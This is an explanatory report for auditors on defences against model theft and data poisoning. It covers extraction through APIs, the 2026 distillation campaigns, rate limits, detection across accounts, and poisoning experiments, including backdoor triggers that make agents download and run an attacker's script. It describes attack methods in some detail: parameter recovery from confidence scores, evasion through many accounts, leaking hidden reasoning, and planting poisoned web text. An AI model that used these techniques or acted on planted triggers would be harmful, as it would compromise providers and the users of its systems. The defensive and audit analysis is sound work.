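# Security controls for model theft and data poisoning: what auditable frameworks require and what auditors can verify

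## Model theft, data poisoning and what an auditor checks

Model theft and data poisoning are attacks on machine-learning systems. Model theft means obtaining a model, or a working copy of its abilities, without permission. Data poisoning means inserting or altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Customers and regulators increasingly ask organisations that deploy machine-learning models to prove that they guard against both. The usual proof is an audit, in which someone compares what the organisation does with written requirements.

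Most of those requirements concern controls. A control is a policy, procedure or technical measure meant to reduce a named risk, and a control framework is a catalogue of controls against which an auditor can assess an organisation. Security auditors have used such catalogues for decades to check who can read a file or change a database. These checks only partly cover model theft and data poisoning, because a thief can take a model without copying any file and an attacker can poison a dataset without breaking into any system.

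### Theft from a small lender

A hypothetical lender downloads a language model whose developer has published the weights, the learned parameters that determine how the model responds. It fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on several years of its customers' messages until the model can sort incoming messages by subject, flag signs of fraud and draft replies. The model works well enough that the lender sells other firms access to it through an API, an interface that their software can call. Each firm gets a key, a secret string that identifies it in every request. The lender keeps the weights on rented servers, and every three months its engineers add recent messages to the training data and fine-tune the model again.

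Someone with access to those servers could copy the file of weights, which is called weight theft. A client with a valid key could instead send the model a great many messages and use the answers to reconstruct its parameters or behaviour, which is called model extraction. One common method is distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Developers often distil their own models, but the practice becomes extraction when someone does it without permission and at scale. In that case, only answers the client has paid for leave the lender's servers.

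The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of such attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025), a project to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI, lists the taxonomy as directly related work. The taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge, among other things. It includes model extraction among the privacy attacks because researchers in the field use "privacy" for the confidentiality of the model as well as of people's data. The basic form of the attack requires only query access, the ability to submit inputs and receive answers, which is what the lender sells. According to work it cites, an attacker cannot obtain an exact copy, but can realistically aim for a different model that performs about as well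 at the same task.

This taxonomy has no separate identifier for weight theft. Vassilev and colleagues cover only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leave attacks on the underlying platform to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies. Copying a file from a server presumably counts as a platform attack.

The threat matrix in OWASP's *0. AI Security Overview* includes model theft. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit community that publishes free guidance on software security. The matrix is part of its AI Exchange, a guide that volunteers edit continuously. It lists three ways a model can lose its confidentiality: harvesting inputs and outputs through ordinary use, breaking into the deployed system, and taking the parameters from the engineering environment. Engineers who fine-tune every quarter tend to leave copies of the weights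 on training servers, and a control that covers only the live service does not protect those copies.

The two taxonomies draw slightly different boundaries between attacks. In a side-channel attack, an attacker infers facts about a model from its response times, power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. Vassilev and colleagues treat this as a technique of model extraction, while OWASP's *4. Runtime conventional security threats* groups it with break-ins to the live system. The names have also changed. OWASP's *LLM10*, an entry in an older list of risks to language models, uses "model theft" for both copied weights and functional equivalents, and a 2025 edition of OWASP's AI Exchange uses "model theft through use" for what the current edition calls "model exfiltration". An auditor who inherits a list of controls therefore has to establish which attack each control addresses before looking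 for evidence, because evidence of weight theft is mainly in storage access logs, while evidence of extraction is mainly in API request logs.

A thief gets the product for free. OWASP explains that the thief can also use the private copy to rehearse other attacks, such as messages worded to get past the fraud flag, without facing the owner's rate limits, access controls or detection. A stolen model may also disclose training data, according to OWASP's *3. Development-time threats*, and the lender's training data is customers' correspondence.

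### Poisoned data and tampered models

Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. In model poisoning, the adversary controls the model and its parameters. Slipping messages into the lender's training set before the next quarterly run would be data poisoning, while changing the numbers in the finished weights file or replacing the file would be direct tampering with the model. OWASP makes the same distinction and sorts direct tampering by whether it happens at a supplier, in the development environment (where it also counts altered code, configuration and libraries) or in the live system. The lender is exposed in all three places because it started from a downloaded model.

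A checksum shows why an auditor needs the distinction. It is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and for practical purposes any edit to the file will change it. OWASP recommends recording the checksum of the approved weights after training and comparing it before deployment. If the lender does this, it will detect an edited or substituted file but not poisoned training data, because the recorded checksum was calculated from weights that the poison had already affected.

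OWASP lists changes to data in storage, in transit and at a supplier, all of which an insider may be well placed to make. It also lists manipulation of ordinary data entry while the system is in use. Such manipulation is a particular problem for a company that trains on its customers' messages. Anyone with an account can write to the lender, and what they write may be in the training set three months later. In the real incidents that Vassilev and colleagues describe, attackers likewise sent crafted material to Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the VirusTotal malware service, all of which kept learning from what outsiders submitted.

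Some poisoners want general damage, which ordinary performance tests tend to reveal. Others want a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. An attacker might send the lender many messages that contain the same odd reference number but are otherwise unsuspicious, hoping the model learns to pass any message with that number as free of fraud. OWASP says backdoors are hard to find because a model has no code that a reviewer could search for them, people can't interpret its parameters, and testers typically use normal cases, which don't contain the trigger.

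| Attack | What happens at the lender | Label in Vassilev and colleagues | Label in OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | An intruder or employee copies the weights file | None; left to conventional taxonomies | Direct runtime model leak; direct development-time model leak |
| Model extraction | A client with a valid key harvests answers | Model extraction (NISTAML.031) | Model exfiltration |
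| Data poisoning | Someone plants messages that enter the training set | Data poisoning (NISTAML.013); backdoor poisoning (.023); targeted poisoning (.024) | Data poisoning |
| Direct tampering with the model | Someone edits or replaces the weights | Model poisoning (NISTAML.011, .026, .051) | Model poisoning: development-environment, supply-chain or runtime |

### Making a requirement auditable

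A requirement is auditable when it has a named owner, an observable act, a frequency or threshold, and a record that the act produces. Suppose the lender's security policy contains the sentence "Protect the model from theft". That sentence has none of these, so an auditor could not determine whether the lender had met it.

OWASP's *2. Input threats* contains the raw material for a better version. It recommends limiting how often each user, key or session may query the model, setting an overall cap against attackers who spread their queries over many accounts, and logging an event whenever someone exceeds a limit. With an owner and some numbers, the lender's sentence might become:

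> The head of platform engineering sets a limit of 5,000 requests a day for each API key and a daily limit for all keys combined. The API gateway refuses requests above either limit and logs the key, the time and the request count. A security analyst reviews every breach of a limit within two working days and records the decision in a ticket. The head of platform engineering keeps the logs and tickets for two years.

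The figures are illustrative; OWASP advises basing real ones on usage analytics or the expected workload. An auditor can now ask the head of platform engineering to open the configuration, then send test requests above the limit, list the breaches in the log and look for the matching tickets. All of this is evidence, meaning the documents, settings, records, interviews and test results on which an auditor bases a finding.

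The new wording covers only extraction. Weight theft needs its own requirement, such as a quarterly review in which the infrastructure lead checks which accounts can read any copy of the weights, including copies on training servers, and signs a list of the accounts kept and removed. These two requirements are more precise than the vague sentence they replace, but together they cover less.

The owner can also be outside the company. OWASP suggests listing every dataset, model, prompt and tool in a system and assigning an owner or supplier to each. An organisation that cannot operate a control should require the supplier to operate it and verify the supplier's evidence. If the lender had fine-tuned a model on a supplier's platform, it might never have held the weights, and its auditor would depend on the supplier's evidence about who can copy them.

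### Design, operation and samples

A limit of five million requests a day would be as easy to audit as a limit of 5,000, but it would hinder almost nobody. Auditors therefore assess two properties of a control separately. Design effectiveness is whether the control would address the risk if it worked as described. Operating effectiveness is whether it worked as described throughout the audited period. A limit on each key without an overall cap is weak in design if one person can open twenty client accounts. A well-chosen limit fails in operation if an engineer lifts it for a large client and forgets to restore it, or if nobody reads the breach log while the analyst is on leave.

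When software enforces a control, an auditor can often test the setting once and then check that nobody changed it during the audit period. But each human review is a separate act that may not have happened. The population is the complete set of items, such as all breaches in a year, and the sample is the set of items the auditor picks to examine.

The auditor needs to sample from the gateway's log of breaches and then search for the matching tickets, because a list of tickets supplied by the lender would omit any breaches that nobody reviewed. Even then, if the analyst skipped 5% of the reviews in a large population, a random sample of 25 breaches will include none of the skipped ones about 28% of the time (0.95 to the power of 25).

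### Kinds of assurance

The same settings and tickets can support documents that provide very different levels of assurance. In a self-assessment, the lender's own staff compare its controls with a checklist, usually one they chose. OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard, which has three levels of verification, is one such checklist. The result is useful to the lender's managers, but a client that relies on it is trusting the lender's own account of its controls.

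For certification, an independent body audits the lender against a published standard or scheme and issues a certificate, which the lender may show to anyone. The certificate normally identifies the standard and the part of the business that the audit covered, but gives little or no detail about individual tests. An attestation report usually contains more, but it is meant mainly for clients and their auditors, who often have to sign a confidentiality agreement first. For this report, an independent accounting firm examines the controls that the lender's management has described, measures them against set criteria and gives a formal opinion. Detailed versions also list each test and each exception.

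A regulatory conformity assessment checks a product against legal requirements, generally before the product is allowed on the market. Authorities and buyers in that market rely on the result. Depending on the law and the product, the assessor may be either the provider itself or an independent body designated by the state.

Frameworks also differ in what an assessor measures an organisation against. OWASP contrasts control-focused standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for managing information security, with outcome-based rules, such as the EU AI Act. Under outcome-based rules, an organisation also has to show that it has reduced its risks sufficiently. For model theft and data poisoning, this is much harder than showing that controls are in place.

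### Working controls, successful attacks

A client of the lender that sends 4,900 requests a day collects 147,000 pairs of messages and answers in 30 days. It stays under the daily limit of 5,000, so the log contains no breach, the analyst has nothing to review, and the auditor finds no exception. Vassilev and colleagues warn that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get around both query limits and the detection of suspicious queries.

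Poisoning can pass an audit in the same way. The lender may keep a provenance record for every message in its training set, showing where the data came from, who changed it and when. If a poisoned message arrived through the customer contact form, the record will correctly list a customer as the source. Statistical screening may also miss the message because, as OWASP acknowledges, a skilled attacker can design samples that blend into the normal data.

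In both cases the control is present and operates as described, but the attack still succeeds. Any fault lies in the control's design, which an auditor has little basis for judging. Cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues observe that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and that developers adopt many defences because they appear to work in practice. An auditor judging whether a query limit or a data check would address the risk therefore relies on attack experiments that measure how many queries it takes to make a useful copy of a model and how few poisoned samples it takes to plant a backdoor.

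## Model extraction through an API: what rate limits and logs can show

The number of queries an attacker needs depends largely on what the API returns with each answer. Some prediction services return a label with a confidence score, which estimates how likely the label is to be correct. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr et al., 2016) reports using such scores to extract models from two commercial services, BigML and Amazon.

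An attacker can calculate a simple model's parameters from its exact scores. Suppose the lender's fraud flag were a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of a message by a weight, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability p. The attacker can recover the total from p, because it equals ln(p/(1 − p)). Each answer then gives a linear equation in which only the weights and the constant are unknown. A model with 50 features has 51 unknowns, so 51 suitable queries are enough to solve for all of them, and no daily limit that a paying client would accept could prevent this.

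Tramèr and colleagues call restricting the information that the API returns the most obvious countermeasure. If the API rounds 0.2000 to 0.2, the true probability may be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 and its log-odds anything from about −1.73 to −1.10, so the attacker can no longer solve exactly for the model's parameters. If the API returns only the label, the attacker has to train a substitute model on chosen inputs and their labels, which the paper describes as less effective but still potentially harmful.

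Language models have far too many parameters for this method, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered one layer of several commercial models through ordinary API access. The last layer of a language model is a matrix that turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every word fragment in the vocabulary. Because the list is much shorter than the vocabulary, the scores follow a regular pattern. The team used this pattern to work out the length of the list and then the matrix, apart from transformations that don't affect the output. For under $20, they extracted the whole matrix of OpenAI's ada and babbage models and found that the internal lists had 1,024 and 2,048 entries. They also found the exact length for gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that extracting its matrix would cost less than $2,000 in queries. OpenAI and Google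 have since changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

Extracting one layer does not give an attacker a working copy of the model. To copy the model's abilities, an attacker can use distillation, which needs many more queries than extracting a layer but uses only the text of ordinary answers. Removing scores from the API therefore does not stop it.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges to them, made through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies mainly sought Claude's skill at coding, using software tools and reasoning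 through long tasks.

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is a mean of about 670 per account. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the campaigns lasted from weeks to months, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Over 30 days, the mean is about 22 exchanges a day. The average account could have made all its requests in one day without reaching the lender's limit of 5,000 requests a day for each key.

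The mean doesn't show how exchanges per account differed between the companies. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, which implies several thousand exchanges for each. If there were 500 accounts, they averaged 6,800 exchanges each, or about 227 a day over 30 days. The lender's gateway would still have allowed all of them.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies used proxy services, which resell access through large pools of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

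OpenAI had made similar complaints in a letter to a US congressional committee on 12 February, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. The letter described Chinese firms using third-party routers and unauthorised resellers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September, describes an attempt in July to obtain "protected reasoning", the working that a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI hides this working from users, partly because it makes good training data. The operators manipulated the models into repeating the hidden text, without breaking the encryption or entering a database.

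This campaign spread its requests even more thinly across users. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests with an extraction pattern from more than 4,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI traced related activity to over 15,000 users and said it had shut the campaign down by 28 July. It attributed a core cluster to people associated with Moonshot, but could not tell whether all the operators belonged to a single actor.

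Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers distillation among other abuses. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes one of Anthropic's cases, in which Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts over ten days.

| Activity | Reported by | Accounts | Requests | Mean for each account |
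|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, weeks to months | Anthropic | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670 in total |
| Moonshot relay, ten days | Tom's Hardware | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 56, or fewer than 6 a day |
| Attempts to extract OpenAI's hidden reasoning, two days | The Tribune | Over 4,000 | 16,000 | About 4, or 2 a day |

Google has joined Anthropic and OpenAI in arguing that distillation lets rivals reproduce advanced abilities faster and more cheaply, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. US agencies also say Google's Gemini models are among the targets.

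The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to Fox News when it published its story in February. Moonshot denied in July that it had used distillation to create its Kimi K3 model. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Chinese officials told the US Commerce Department that distillation is a standard technique and that they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Also in July, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against firms whose covert, large-scale distillation amounted to such theft.

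In September three US security agencies made the accusation formal. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused, and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. But it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 came out. The campaigns may still have happened, but the error is a reason to ask for the underlying records before relying on the advisory's account of which models were used to train which.

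### How much ability the campaigns transferred

Counting exchanges does not measure what the copying company gained. Klein told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", but Anthropic could not quantify them precisely.

*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, gives a more sceptical estimate. It describes DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible for a new model. For Moonshot and MiniMax together, it assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (word fragments) per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is substantial compared with the 20 billion tokens in the fine-tuning dataset of Olmo 3, an open model. However, researchers have often found that training a student model on a particular teacher's answers makes it worse. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, also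 requires the student to generate most of the material itself. The article concludes that Anthropic has fair grounds for concern but that distillation is not a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' results.

OpenAI trained copies of the same student model on a teacher model's work in coding and defensive security. One copy saw the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other saw only what an ordinary user sees, including summaries of the reasoning. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the student with the exact reasoning usually did better after the first round of training. After a further round, it did better only at the largest computing budget tested, and the other student did better at smaller budgets. Hiding the reasoning therefore withholds useful information, but someone copying the model can still learn a good deal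 from the visible answers.

### Rate limits and identity checks

A rate limit stops a single client from collecting answers quickly, but an attacker can get around it by using more accounts. A campaign of 16 million exchanges over 60 days would need 54 accounts if each were limited to 5,000 requests a day, about 2,700 at 100 a day and about 13,300 at 20 a day. The network in Anthropic's February case had enough accounts to work within even the lowest of these limits, which would have stopped an honest developer within minutes of starting to test a program.

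An overall cap is more useful to a small company. If the lender's clients normally send 60,000 requests a day in total, an extra 20,000 will stand out, whereas a large provider could easily miss the same increase. But the lender's model does a much narrower job than Claude, so a useful copy would presumably take far fewer than 16 million exchanges, and a patient attacker could spread them out to stay under the cap.

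Because the lender's gateway logs only the requests it refuses, a campaign that used many keys and stayed under the overall cap would leave no entry in the log. To detect one, the lender would also have to log accepted requests, which means storing more of its clients' data, or at least more data about their use of the service.

Accounts are harder for an attacker to open if the provider checks who is opening them. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most. Students and small firms therefore do much of the extra paperwork. The checks produce a file for each customer, so an auditor can sample from the list of all accounts opened during the year and ask for the matching files.

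Even complete files would leave distillers several routes. NSA, CISA and FBI report that teams of developers share premium subscriptions bought in bulk, and that some intermediaries automatically obscure the user's identifying details. A provider that sells through a cloud platform may also depend on the platform's checks. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that some distillers never open an account and instead buy logs of conversations that other people have held through legitimate accounts. The provider's own log then shows only a genuine customer using the service.

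OKDIARIO reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts in a week, which suggests that fraudulent accounts remain easy to replace.

### Coarser outputs and hidden reasoning

A model that returns scores can make its output coarser by giving fewer decimal places or only a label. This weakens the equation-solving attack, and an auditor can test it with a single request, which may be why HITRUST's AI security certification includes a requirement on output precision. Clients who use the precise number lose detail. If the lender's fraud flag reported only "high" or "low", a client with 300 flagged messages could no longer read the riskiest first.

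Language model providers restrict access to the model's reasoning but return its answer unaltered. Anthropic and OpenAI both encrypt the reasoning and send it to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request so that the model can continue its work. In the July campaign, operators exploited this exchange to recover text that the encryption was supposed to hide.

One response, described in Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, is to check that encrypted reasoning comes back to the API with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If they differ, Anthropic's API now returns an error or, if the developer has chosen this option, removes the reasoning and continues. Honest developers also change earlier messages, for instance to shorten a long conversation, and some have had to rewrite their software. Removing the reasoning lets their requests through but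 can significantly increase the number of tokens they pay for.

The rule applies to all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on Fable 5.1 and Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 it exempts accounts created before 31 August 2026. An auditor who tested only a newly created account would see the control work on all of these models and miss the exemption, so the sample has to include an account created before that date on each model.

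OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports a test of the company's new safeguards in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning the model had generated for an earlier prompt. On average, they succeeded in 54.0% of cases against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the updated ones. In a second test, which OKDIARIO also describes, the attackers tried to recover the reasoning for the current request, and their success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. If the rates in the first test applied to single real-world requests, 16,000 attempts would produce about 8,640 successes under the old safeguards and 32 under the new.

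OpenAI designed and ran both tests, so they are evidence only about the attacks it thought to include. Outsiders had already found attacks that the companies had missed. According to Tom's Hardware, the August 2026 paper *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* describes attacks that obtained hidden reasoning in plain text in tests on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The attacks stopped working after the providers acknowledged the report. An audit in June could have correctly confirmed that all the reasoning left the providers' servers encrypted, without detecting that these attacks could obtain it in plain text.

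Hiding a model's reasoning also removes one way for customers to supervise the model. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that users pay for this text and need it to trace errors in automated work, because it is often the first sign that a process has gone wrong.

NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend that a provider subtly alter its responses when it suspects distillation, to make the collected data less useful. They report that distillers check the quality of the data they collect to detect such countermeasures. An honest customer suspected by mistake might not run such checks, and so might not notice the worse answers. A provider that adopts this control should record every altered response and the reason for it, because otherwise nobody will be able to count those mistakes.

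### Detection across accounts

The accounts in the February campaigns looked more suspicious as a group than individually. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times and shared payment methods. It also saw variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at one narrow ability. The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for usage out of proportion to the subscription.

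A provider that compares accounts in this way can ban a whole network at once. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that the company's controls reduced harvested data by around 90 to 99%. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists those controls as restrictions on moving reasoning between accounts, a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, and bans and usage caps for persistent abusers. The figure covers their combined effect and does not isolate the effect of any one control.

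KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, an article on a French technology site, points out that no independent auditor has checked these results and that attackers may have moved to other providers. Anthropic also counts only the reasoning tokens that it recognises distillers as having extracted from its own platform. A network that learned to escape detection would disappear from the figures and make the defence look better.

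Anthropic puts the classifier's false positive rate below 0.1%, but if distillation is rare, many of the flagged requests could still be innocent. Suppose that one request in a thousand comes from a distiller, and that the classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Out of a million requests, it would flag 900 correctly and 999 wrongly. The real proportions are not public, but an auditor should ask for them, because the false positive rate alone is not enough to calculate what share of the flagged customers are innocent.

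Those customers may also have to pay for blocked requests. According to KultureGeek, Anthropic has charged for some of these since 24 September, in order to make repeated attempts expensive. The company says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic.

Detection across accounts produces a more detailed record than a rate limit does. Each case should include an alert, a list of linked accounts, the signals that link them and a decision by a named person. An auditor can sample the alerts and trace each to its decision. Testing for missed campaigns is much harder. One way is to have a separate team run a small simulated campaign from several accounts, without warning the analysts, and see whether it triggers an alert.

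The lender could do a modest version of this. It has a few dozen business clients and knows them by name, so it could easily spot two that used the same payment card or sent nearly identical messages, if someone checked. It could not see whether a client was also harvesting answers from other companies' models, which is why Anthropic, OpenAI and the US agencies all want providers to share what they find.

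### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is a statistical pattern that the provider adds to the model's answers, for example by slightly favouring certain words according to a secret key. A model trained on enough of these answers may pick up the pattern. A fingerprint is a small set of unusual inputs to which the original model gives distinctive answers. If a suspect model gives the same answers, it may be a copy.

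Neither fingerprinting nor watermarking prevents extraction, but both make it possible to check a suspect model for traces of it, which request logs alone don't allow. Fingerprints have almost no effect on honest users as long as nobody would send the inputs that trigger them by accident. Watermarks may affect the wording of every answer, and therefore its quality.

A distiller can weaken the evidence by rephrasing the answers before training on them, discarding odd ones, or mixing the output of several teachers. NSA, CISA and FBI list Claude, GPT and Gemini models among those that Moonshot distilled. A match can also have an innocent cause, because people publish a lot of AI-generated text and a developer may collect some of it from the web. The owner must also be able to query the suspect model, which is impossible if the thief uses it only in private.

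Anthropic did not base its February attributions on either technique. An organisation that claims to rely on one should be able to produce a written test procedure and a record of the key or fingerprint inputs dated before any dispute. The lender could also distil a small copy of its own model, with and without rephrasing the answers, to see whether the mark survives. It should run the same test on unrelated models to measure how often they match by chance.

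### What a log can prove

A complete request log can show which account sent which question, when it did so, and that it received an answer, but not what happened to the answer afterwards. Any training on the answers takes place on someone else's computers, and a client that saves the lender's answers for its own compliance records generates the same log entries as one that is using them to build a copy of the model.

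The content of a single request seldom shows whether someone is extracting a model. Anthropic gives an example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which any customer might write. Even a request plainly worded to extract hidden reasoning doesn't show that the attempt succeeded. OpenAI said the activity it saw in July was "not necessarily successful".

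Identifying the person behind an account requires further evidence. Anthropic matched request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with MiniMax's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This circumstantial evidence is persuasive, but an auditor with only the lender's gateway log could not have assembled it.

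The law is also unsettled. The Straits Times notes that distillation is not in itself illegal. LawAI, a legal research organisation, explains that a trade secret must be something its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, while anyone with an account can get ordinary answers. In its view, the strongest argument that mass distillation is theft is that distillers use unusual means, such as coordinated proxy accounts, to learn more than a normal customer could.

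It is much easier to prove that a client broke its contract. If the lender's terms forbid sharing keys, using false identities and training competing models, account records and the request log may be enough to prove the first two. Proof of the third would have to come from the other company's training records, a former employee or the copied model itself.

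## Poisoned training data: what data checks and provenance records can show

Researchers used to measure data poisoning as a share of the training data. Experiments on pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, typically assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage, such as 0.1%. Larger datasets therefore seemed safer, because an outsider could not realistically plant even 0.1% of the text used to train a large model.

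### The 250-document experiment

A team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested fixed numbers of poisoned documents instead (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which is about 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

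Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to make a model write gibberish when its input contained the trigger and behave normally otherwise. To measure this, the team gave each model 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its continuations. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and a rise of 50 was enough to indicate visibly degraded text.

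The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so diluting the poison more than twentyfold did not stop the attack.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in fine-tuning, the only kind of training that the hypothetical lender does. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the backdoor. They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's API. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a later experiment on several open models, in which poisoning 2% of the refusal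 examples made the attack succeed on over 90% of prompts with the trigger and almost never without it. The lender therefore can't assume that having many genuine messages will make a few hundred bad ones harmless.

The 250-document result is still narrow. Producing gibberish is one of the simplest behaviours to plant, and Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to poison a model into writing insecure code or ignoring its safety training. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Souly and colleagues also did not give their pretrained models the further training that turns a raw model into a product. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns against reading the result as proof that 250 documents could make a frontier model leak data.

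### Backdoors that run commands

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) fills part of this gap. Hu, Hu and colleagues pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then trained each model, using only clean data, to act as an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download a script from the attacker's web address and run it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so one planted command can serve many purposes.

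One trigger was a string of ten rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on one particular company's machines. When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with such a path and on 10.5% of prompts with the rare string. This measure suits an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but it makes the rate look high, since 92.7% is compatible with a success rate as low as 8% on a single attempt.

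The most effective documents stated the rule in ordinary prose and contained no examples of the attack. For instance, a note about a software fix mentioned that a certain path now calls for the command. Documents that imitated a conversation between a user and a compromised agent look more suspicious and are easier to filter out, and their success rate with the file-path trigger was only 3.2%.

Hu and colleagues also found that ordinary testing did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned agents never ran the command on a standard set of clean prompts, and did so in at most 0.06% of samples on a second set. On general benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

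These results come from far more poison than Souly and colleagues used. At 0.1%, the attacker contributes about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the agent still ran the command on 1.4% of prompts with the rare string. But this was a single training run, and with 20 times as much poison, the agent ran the command on only 0.8% of those prompts. They did not test the more dangerous file-path trigger at these lower rates. A backdoor that runs commands can survive clean training, but nobody has shown that 250 documents are enough to make it reliable.

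### How planted text reaches a training set

Anthropic argues that getting poisoned documents into somebody else's training data is harder for an attacker than writing them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the odds of getting them in by one simple route, posting comments on public web pages.

Researchers found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on. They then replaced existing comments with poisoned text in stored copies of the pages, so no live website was affected. The tool that extracts plain text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters for language, quality and other defects. Multiplying the three figures gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt to poison a random page would get text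 into the training data.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Trying only pages with comment sections would reduce that to about 6,300, if every page accepted the comment and the crawler later visited it. Automated posting software could post to either number of pages. Advertisements didn't work because their text doesn't appear in the version of the page that the crawler saves.

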